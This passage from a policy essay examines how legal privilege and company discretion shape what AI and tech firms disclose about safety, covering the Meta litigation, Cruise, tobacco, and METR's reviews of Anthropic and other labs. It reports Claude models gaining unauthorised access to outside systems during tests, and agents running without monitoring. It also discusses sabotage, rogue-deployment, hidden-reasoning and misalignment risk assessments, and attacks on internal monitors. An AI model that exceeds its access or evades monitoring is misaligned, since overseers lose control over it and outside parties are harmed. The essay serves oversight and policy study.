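The lawyers in those studies spoke anonymously and in general terms. Litigation against Meta has revealed specific advice that its lawyers gave to researchers, and courts in Washington and California have disagreed about whether the plaintiffs may read it.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that the company had broken consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents and then took them back, saying they were privileged. In them, Meta's researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them between November 2022 and July 2023. Meta was already facing federal litigation in California over harm to young users.

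On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams described four documents in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation for Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research.

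The judge assumed that the documents were privileged. The District argued that Meta had waived the privilege because an executive had publicly denied that the company commissions research and then buries it, and because its researchers had answered general questions under oath about lawyers' involvement. The judge rejected this argument because neither the executive nor the researchers had disclosed any particular legal advice. An AI company that talks publicly about its safety testing could rely on the same reasoning.

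The District won on the crime-fraud exception, which in Washington, D.C., also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, and gave the company seven days to produce the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta called the exchanges routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

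Meta asked the judge to reconsider her order. She refused on January 5, 2026, saying the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

A week later Peter Hyun Kang, the federal magistrate judge handling discovery in the California litigation, reached the opposite result on the same four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his reasoning at length from a version dated June 5. Kang agreed that privilege does not protect advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly. But he found that nothing had been destroyed:

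- Two documents concerned possible changes to the proposal for a study called MYST. A researcher wrote that the wording was "ultimately" not modified, and Meta had already produced seven versions of the study.
- The third showed that researchers had discussed redesigning MYST with the lawyers. The two disputed messages did not mention changing or deleting any evidence, and earlier drafts still existed.
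- In the fourth, a lawyer suggested several changes to the slides for a presentation. The slides did change, but Meta had kept the originals.

Kang let Meta withhold the lawyers' advice but ordered it to hand over the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could compare them. He would reconsider if those versions did not exist. State attorneys general challenged Meta's privilege claims again, this time over a slide deck. In a May 18 order, unsealed in early June, Kang ruled the same way again, requiring Meta to produce the original deck but protecting the messages, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

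Meta meanwhile asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders, and the court refused in July. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Because Meta had to meet such a strict standard, the refusal does not mean the court agreed with everything Williams wrote.

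### Why the courts disagreed

Williams and Kang applied different law. Kang noted that the D.C. version of the exception is worded differently from the Ninth Circuit's. Williams required only probable cause, whereas the Ninth Circuit has required proof that the exception more likely than not applies.

They also looked at different evidence. Kang considered sworn statements from the employees involved and Meta's confirmation that it had kept earlier drafts. Williams relied mainly on the messages. According to the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), she refused to consider the employees' statements.

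The most important difference between Kang and Williams was over what the lawyers might have done wrong. Kang looked at whether they had destroyed evidence, which Meta could disprove by producing the drafts. Williams was concerned that they might have obscured liability, and a lawyer can do that without deleting anything. A state court in Los Angeles sided with Kang on January 15. It held that lawyers may give confidential advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

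In a joint brief, the Chamber, a business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, objected that almost any advice about reducing legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove. Lawyers routinely warn employees against presenting a guess as the company's conclusion or writing "this is negligence" in their notes. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The Chamber argued that companies will stop asking for such advice if it counts as misconduct. It also objected to a second ground Williams gave in January, that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. On that view, plaintiffs could defeat privilege in many cases simply by alleging fraud. LCJ's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc and Instagram, LLC v. District of Columbia* describes a similar brief, in which a group that campaigns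 on civil litigation rules complained that Williams had never identified an actual crime or fraud.

The Chamber is right that "obfuscating" liability is too vague a test, because a lawyer who corrects an exaggerated sentence and one who removes an accurate finding both make a plaintiff's job harder. Kang's test is sensible for a court but does little for oversight inside the company. If a lawyer softens a slide deck before a meeting, plaintiffs may obtain both versions three years later, but the executives at the meeting will have seen only the softened one. A trustee or council member would also see only that version.

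### The researcher's testimony

Four states wanted Jason Sattizahn, who had studied users of Meta's virtual reality products, to tell a jury in Oakland that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta said those conversations were privileged.

On August 21, 2026, Chief District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to bar all of his testimony and said she would consider each conversation separately. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice and would not enforce a claim that "a lawyer with a business hat on told him to change things". But she protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

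In an example Gonzalez Rogers used, a lawyer tells a researcher in a privileged conversation to change report "A", and the company publishes the new version as "A1". The researcher may not repeat the conversation but may generally tell the jury what was in A. This follows the old distinction between communications and facts. In the running example, the lead tester could tell a court that the first draft recommended delaying the release, even if the reason for cutting that sentence remained secret.

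In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case. Gonzalez Rogers attributed the difference to California's privilege rules, which depend on the relationship between lawyer and client, while the Ninth Circuit's test depends on the main purpose of each communication. A lawyer's edits to an AI safety report might therefore be privileged in a California state court but open to discovery in a federal court in the same state.

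### What became of the research and the trials

The lawyers' attention did not stop MYST, a survey of teenagers and parents that Meta carried out with the University of Chicago. A Los Angeles jury heard about its results in early 2026 and found Meta and Google liable in March. A New Mexico jury also found against Meta that month. Law360 reported that Meta and three other companies settled with a Kentucky school district in May, shortly before what would have been the first federal trial.

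The Oakland trial ended in a settlement on August 26, in its second week and five days after the argument over Sattizahn. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that if the court approves, Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, limit teenagers' daily use and let an independent auditor check its new safety features. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* put the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion, with the rest depending on whether rival companies adopt similar protections. The settlement covers many claims besides the research, so it does not show what the lawyers' advice cost Meta, though the advice did not prevent a multibillion-dollar settlement.

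Disputes over privilege have continued past the states' trial. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March, plaintiffs said they would seek sanctions because Meta had not dropped its privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents until months after the deadline for gathering evidence. In September, lawyers for injured users asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside expert, to check Meta's remaining claims, according to Law360's case page for *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. A company can therefore delay oversight for years by making privilege claims that it eventually drops.

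Managers can also suppress research without involving lawyers. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports the school districts' allegation that Meta then cancelled further work and dismissed the results as tainted by media coverage. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Nobody in that account blames the lawyers, so removing them from safety research would not necessarily get more of it published.

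### The tobacco companies

A Meta employee worried that keeping quiet about Project Mercury would make the company look like the tobacco industry, which knew that cigarettes were harmful and kept that to itself. Tobacco is the best-documented case of lawyers directing research to protect an industry. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major American cigarette companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. She found that their lawyers had told scientists what to study and what to avoid, vetted papers, chosen friendly researchers to fund, and used baseless claims of privilege to conceal documents. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

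The tobacco lawyers worked together across several companies for about half a century, and Kessler reconstructed what they did from an enormous record. Nothing comparable has come out about AI companies. But Kessler's findings show that a privilege designed to help clients obey the law can help them hide scientific results for a very long time, and that exposure can come too late for the people who were harmed.

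### What lawyers can add

Lawyers can also improve safety work. Before ruling against Meta, Williams quoted a remark attributed to the American lawyer and statesman Elihu Root, that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". A general counsel who warns of punitive damages may persuade a company to delay a release when an engineer could not.

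Lawyers also preserve evidence. Once a company expects a lawsuit, its lawyers have to tell employees to keep relevant material, and California's professional rules forbid lawyers from advising anyone to destroy it unlawfully. Kang could order Meta to produce its earlier drafts only because the company still had them. An engineering team that nobody has warned might overwrite old test logs to save space.

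The findings of a lawyer-led investigation don't have to stay secret either. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told officials and journalists about the collision but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate.

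Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's damaging report, nearly 200 pages long, in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. More than 100 employees had known that the car dragged a pedestrian before Cruise met regulators the day after the accident. In some meetings, staff played a video of the dragging without describing what it showed, although a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the crucial part. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive them.

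Readers could weigh that last conclusion against the messages and timeline in the report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the accident and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise had a strong commercial reason to publish because it needed to regain regulators' trust before its cars could return to the road. A company whose dangerous finding is still secret doesn't face that pressure.

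In 2014, General Motors released a long report by outside lawyers on its faulty ignition switches. The next year, a federal court in New York protected the lawyers' interview notes and held that publishing the report had not waived privilege over them. An AI company could likewise publish a law firm's account of a safety failure without exposing every conversation behind it.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary a few paragraphs long, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, and that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision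 did not arise from concerns about product safety or security.

Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said in an interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts may be compatible, since a board can lose trust in someone over safety information without thinking any product unsafe, but an outsider can't tell from the summary. In both investigations lawyers led the work and the company paid for it, so the important difference was what the client chose to publish.

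### What is known about AI companies

OpenAI says its in-house lawyers initiated the copyright tests at issue in the October 2025 order. Lawyers at AI companies have also taken part in decisions about chatbot safety. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal staff were among those who had approved internal rules allowing its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

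OpenAI also used contracts to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, it told departing employees in their exit agreements that they could lose equity they had already earned if they disparaged the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. The agreements restricted what people could say after leaving rather than changing their research, but they could keep a worried tester from speaking to an outside advisor.

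There is no public evidence that a lawyer at an AI company has told testers not to write up a dangerous-capability assessment, to remove a recommendation from one, or to keep one from a director or trustee. These possible effects are inferences from other fields, some more convincing than others.

Of the possible effects, leaving results unwritten is the least likely. A forensic investigator has to write a report, but testing an AI model automatically produces thousands of transcripts and scores, which the company needs to build its safeguards. California's SB 53 also requires the company to publish summaries, which makes it harder to write nothing down, though lawyers may still edit what it publishes.

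Softened wording and missing recommendations are easier to believe, because lawyers in both of the other fields asked for them and because a published summary can have both and still be accurate. In the running example, the company could report that novices did better with the model and leave out the testers' advice to delay the release. The general counsel might pass that advice to the chief executive in person, and the independent director might never hear of it.

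It is also plausible that lawyers limit who sees findings, since Eichen and colleagues recommend doing so for AI testing. The effect on safety would depend on who was left out. Excluding a sales manager would do no harm, but excluding the engineer who is building the next filter could repeat the problem that investigators described after cyberattacks, in which the people with the most technical knowledge never heard the conclusions.

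An advisor can check for some of this without seeing any legal advice. The trustee in the example could ask for the testers' first draft as well as the final report, and could ask the lead tester whether anyone had removed a recommendation. Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach, a company would struggle to claim that the first draft was privileged. If the company refused to provide it, the trustee would at least know that the final report might not be what the testers wrote.

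## What outside reviewers of AI companies have been shown

A company may choose not to show its safety findings to outsiders even when the law allows it. Most of the public evidence on what companies share comes from one contracted evaluator, METR. Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR studied non-public material from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on terms that changed almost every time.

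METR mostly examines whether models might act against their developers' wishes or dangerously speed up AI research. It has published much less about biological weapons, so its reviews are better evidence of how confidential access works than of what a company would do with the uplift trial in the running example.

### Reviews that the company could check first

In August 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had given METR confidential information, including answers to an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR needed it to confirm. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. According to Sato, none of this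 affected METR's conclusions. Outsiders had to take METR's word for that, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

Anthropic went further two months later. It had written a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, an internal critique by its own staff and sample data from its tests. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, under four headings:

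- **Scope.** What kind of material had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- **Justification.** Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- **Balance.** Had Anthropic weighed its own interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality.** Did any of the missing passages matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions small, justified and clearly marked. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how one generation differed from the next, and the state of its internal research. The only missing information that mattered to METR's assessment was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some detail about the difference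 and told readers that it had shared the estimate.

METR had unredacted access but still relied on Anthropic's account of itself. It could not directly verify the estimate of computing power. METR planned to check Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, but it had done only one interview by the time it published. It also could not publish the answers. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes.

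In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer consulted before a release, like the evaluator in the running example, lacks that evidence and needs more from the company's own files.

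In its February 2026 Risk Report, a new kind of document covering all its released models, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was less favourable and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had not asked METR to assess any redactions this time. But the report relied on some non-public evidence, and METR did not review the decision to leave it out. A company can therefore keep evidence from the public without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. METR (2026) also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the same lines.

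Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed part of the next Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, although METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

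Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing that to be published. But the public might never hear about a review that a company vetoed, so the published reviews can't show how often companies veto them.

### The exercise with four companies

METR got more editorial freedom in the pilot exercise it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that none of the companies had the right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy and added some information they suggested.

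A company could still leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information. It could also redact or anonymise its own material. METR mentioned these redactions in the public report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without a note.

METR also sometimes chose to leave out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as how often to object to a redaction.

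METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. The public report describes the industry as a whole, so readers would find it hard to tell which company had the weakest safeguards. That also makes the report less useful to someone suing one of the four companies, though METR does not give this as a reason for avoiding comparisons.

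### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

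METR's most extensive published review, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out three weeks later. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

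METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The public could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states at the start of the report that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it used that right to publish a table of the important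 evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Anthropic's public Risk Report in August omitted uncertainty that METR saw in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up that its research got from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

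A factor of two matters because, under Anthropic's safety policy, the strictest recommended safeguards apply once the pace of AI progress doubles, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version made a close call look more settled than it was, though it was not false.

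### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Anthropic sets its own redaction rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8. The company may redact a public Risk Report for reasons that include complying with the law or a contract, protecting intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from the public, and protecting people's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it.

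Outside reviewers should see much more. Anthropic may redact their copy only as needed to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its own legal rights. A footnote gives the example of information that Anthropic would lose the right to keep confidential by sharing it. That could cover a lawyer's memo, since showing one to a contracted evaluator may waive privilege. Anthropic says such cases would be uncommon, and that it would not redact information from reviewers merely because it was sensitive or might leak. If Anthropic keeps to this, an evaluator who asked for the uplift trial's results and transcripts would get them, and only the general counsel's memo might be withheld.

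Reviewers must protect confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Neither they nor their superiors may hold a financial interest in the company, have a relative or partner who works there, or live with an employee.

Anthropic has to commission a review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are so extensive that outsiders could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought the company would "effectively be grading its own homework" under the first version of this rule, from February 2026. They criticised the rule because it applied so rarely and because Anthropic decides what to redact.

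Anthropic has since given its Trust more power. Under version 3.2, which Anthropic adopted in April (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust can request an outside review at any time, and Anthropic can't appoint a reviewer without the trustees' approval. Once Anthropic's executives have approved a Risk Report, they must also send it, with the internal criticism of it, to the board and the Trust. If the executives justify a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models pose much the same danger, the board and the Trust must approve the report too.

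In the running example, the trustee would read Anthropic's account of the uplift trial and could send an expert to examine it, but the policy does not entitle trustees to the testers' original report or the transcripts. The Risk Report would reach them only after the executives had approved it, and perhaps months after the model's release, because Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. However, if the model were significantly more capable, Anthropic would have to analyse it separately at release.

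The policy is voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Trust. One internal safeguard would be hard for a hostile general counsel to get around, because at least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report unredacted and any of them can object if the public version omits something important.

### What Anthropic published about itself

Anthropic published its second full *Risk Report* on August 14, 2026. It includes sections on its redactions and on changes to the review process, as well as Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Most news coverage focused on the company's decision to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

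The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) treats another disclosure as more serious. Anthropic introduced its classifiers against biological-weapons help in May 2025, but they did not run on a large set of conversations with contractors for the next eleven months.

A finding like that would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer because it is specific and dated, concerns a safeguard against mass casualties, and comes from the company itself. If fear of lawsuits controlled what Anthropic disclosed, this finding should have been among the first it withheld. However, the company had already fixed the problem and nobody is known to have been hurt, so publishing it was less risky than admitting to a danger it had left in place.

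thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through other awkward admissions in the document, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. A company that volunteers so much looks candid, provided it has not silently left out something worse. Jurkovic and colleagues could partly check this because they read the internal version. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public, and these made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

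### What the companies learned

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also lead a company to find incidents it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company told everyone affected, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

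Anthropic's staff had a reason to go back through old files because someone outside the company was about to read them. METR did not find the fourth incident, and Anthropic might have found it anyway.

During the 2025 sabotage review, METR asked whether Anthropic's training put pressure on Claude to make its written reasoning look good, since a model trained that way might learn to hide what it was doing. Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised its report. By METR's count, its significant criticisms fell from six in an earlier draft to three, and its minor ones from 17 to nine.

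Outsiders have also found practical weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* lists new vulnerabilities from both exercises. Lawyers who consider only the legal risks of sharing overlook these benefits.

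### The reasons companies give

Anthropic has given fuller reasons for withholding material than the other companies in METR's exercises have. Four of its public statements can be compared.

| Statement | Commercial secrecy | Misuse or public safety | Privilege | Fear of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions to the sabotage report, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not by name | No |
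| Announcement on evaluators, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Redactions to METR's assessment, November 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

All of the statements mention commercial secrecy. In November, Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of training methods and computing power are also the parts of a safety file with the strongest claim to being trade secrets. Privilege is only implied, in the footnote about legal rights, and none of the statements mentions liability.

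Four statements from one company are a small sample. METR's summary of the four-company exercise does not give reasons for individual redactions, and a company that withdrew without saying so would not have given any. Stated reasons can also be incomplete. "Commercially sensitive" is broad enough to cover something that would merely embarrass the company, and few companies would say they had removed a passage because a jury might read it. Lawyers may also have kept some documents out of the file before METR asked for it.

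METR has read many of the redacted passages, which offers some protection against companies giving false reasons for removing them. In 2025 it agreed that the material Anthropic removed was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse. This evidence suggests that legal privilege has not been a major obstacle to sharing technical findings with an evaluator. Privilege could still explain why other companies share less, but none appears to have said so publicly.

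Companies also have to worry about leaks from evaluators, since each new reviewer gives attackers another possible way to get confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach anything sensitive.

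### An informed reviewer and an informed public

In most of these arrangements, METR learned far more than the public did. Anthropic regards this as a reasonable compromise. It says it can't publish everything, so it lets evaluators examine the sensitive material and report their evidence and conclusions. People rely on financial auditors in much the same way, without checking a company's invoices themselves.

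Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that relying on auditors can work yet for AI. Companies seldom make precise, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone must rely on experts' opaque judgement. Other researchers need to see the evidence so they can dispute what it means.

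The November assessment supports Cotra's view. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Outsiders might have interpreted the same data differently. The best substitute they had for the data was METR's description of what was missing. They could use it to judge how cautious to be, but not whether METR had interpreted the evidence well.

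Publication in this case could do harm beyond reducing Anthropic's profits. If the redacted material explained how the company was speeding up AI research, publishing it could help other developers do the same, and METR was conducting its review because that acceleration might be dangerous. A second independent group could examine the evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own conclusion. That would not satisfy Cotra, but readers would at least know whether two groups of experts agreed. Anthropic's policy allows several reviewers, though it also lets the company divide a report among them so that no two read the same section.

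In the running example, an informed reviewer may be enough for a trustee deciding whether to object to a release, because the trustee needs a reliable expert more than a public debate. Legislators deciding whether all companies should delay similar models have a stronger claim to see the evidence themselves, or at least to hear from experts who disagree about it.

### Dependence on goodwill

METR can't compel a company to show it anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it therefore can't act as a check. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, although Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it reviews. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from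 a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

METR relies on AI companies less for money than for access. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it says other companies have also provided access and free use. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. It could therefore afford to lose any one company's cooperation, but it would then have much less to report on.

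Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR's reviews. METR rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report, called the evidence in the next inadequate, and said Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company believed it had not reached. An evaluator that cared only about pleasing its host would not have published these criticisms. METR's account of the four-company exercise suggests that its dependence on the companies affects smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest and which unflattering details to leave out.

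More companies have promised access since then. Anthropic and others signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with evaluators does not specify which files they will see, and a company facing its first serious lawsuit over a model may share much less. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access while both agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what a company would show an evaluator who was about to conclude that the risk was high.

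## Whether a statutory shield would let companies share more

METR can read companies' files only while the companies allow it, and a company that expects a lawsuit may withdraw permission. Supporters of a statutory shield want to remove that reason for withdrawing. American courts and legislatures have tried versions of the idea for hospitals, airlines, factories, banks and computer networks, but researchers have measured the results for only a few of them.

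### The privilege for self-criticism

Judges first tried to create a shield themselves. After Frank Bredice died in 1966, the plaintiff in a malpractice suit asked for the minutes of hospital staff meetings about his death. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C. refused in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970), reasoning that doctors would stop criticising each other's work if a plaintiff could quote them in court. A plaintiff could still overcome the protection by showing exceptional necessity.

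Companies in other industries soon claimed the same protection, which lawyers call the self-critical analysis privilege. Courts that accept it usually require four things:

- The document contains the company's critical analysis of itself.
- The public has a strong interest in the free flow of such information.
- Discovery would reduce that flow.
- The company expected to keep the document confidential, and did.

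The Ninth Circuit refused to apply the privilege to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, hurt his back when he slipped on deck. He blamed oil from a leaking fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial judge withheld most of them, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent. The appeals court ordered a new trial in which Dowling would have the minutes.

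The court thought companies would rarely stop reviewing safety because of discovery, since they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. Carmakers had kept testing their cars after the Pinto verdict. The court also warned that a privilege for product safety reviews would create a "nearly insurmountable barrier" for plaintiffs seeking punitive damages. It was more sympathetic to a privilege for investigations after an accident, where fear of disclosure is more likely to discourage frank analysis.

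The uplift trial in the running example is a safety review conducted before any accident, so *Dowling* would defeat the company's claim to this privilege in a federal-law case. A California appeals court rejected the privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) because state law leaves the creation of privileges to the legislature. Lindsay and Solbakken's *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege* describes it as having had a "badgered existence" in the federal circuit that includes New York. Companies sometimes win, and Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* cites *Tice v. American Airlines* as a successful claim. But a company can't rely on a privilege that most courts refuse, and because the privilege requires confidentiality, it is an awkward way to encourage sharing.

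### Hospitals and airlines

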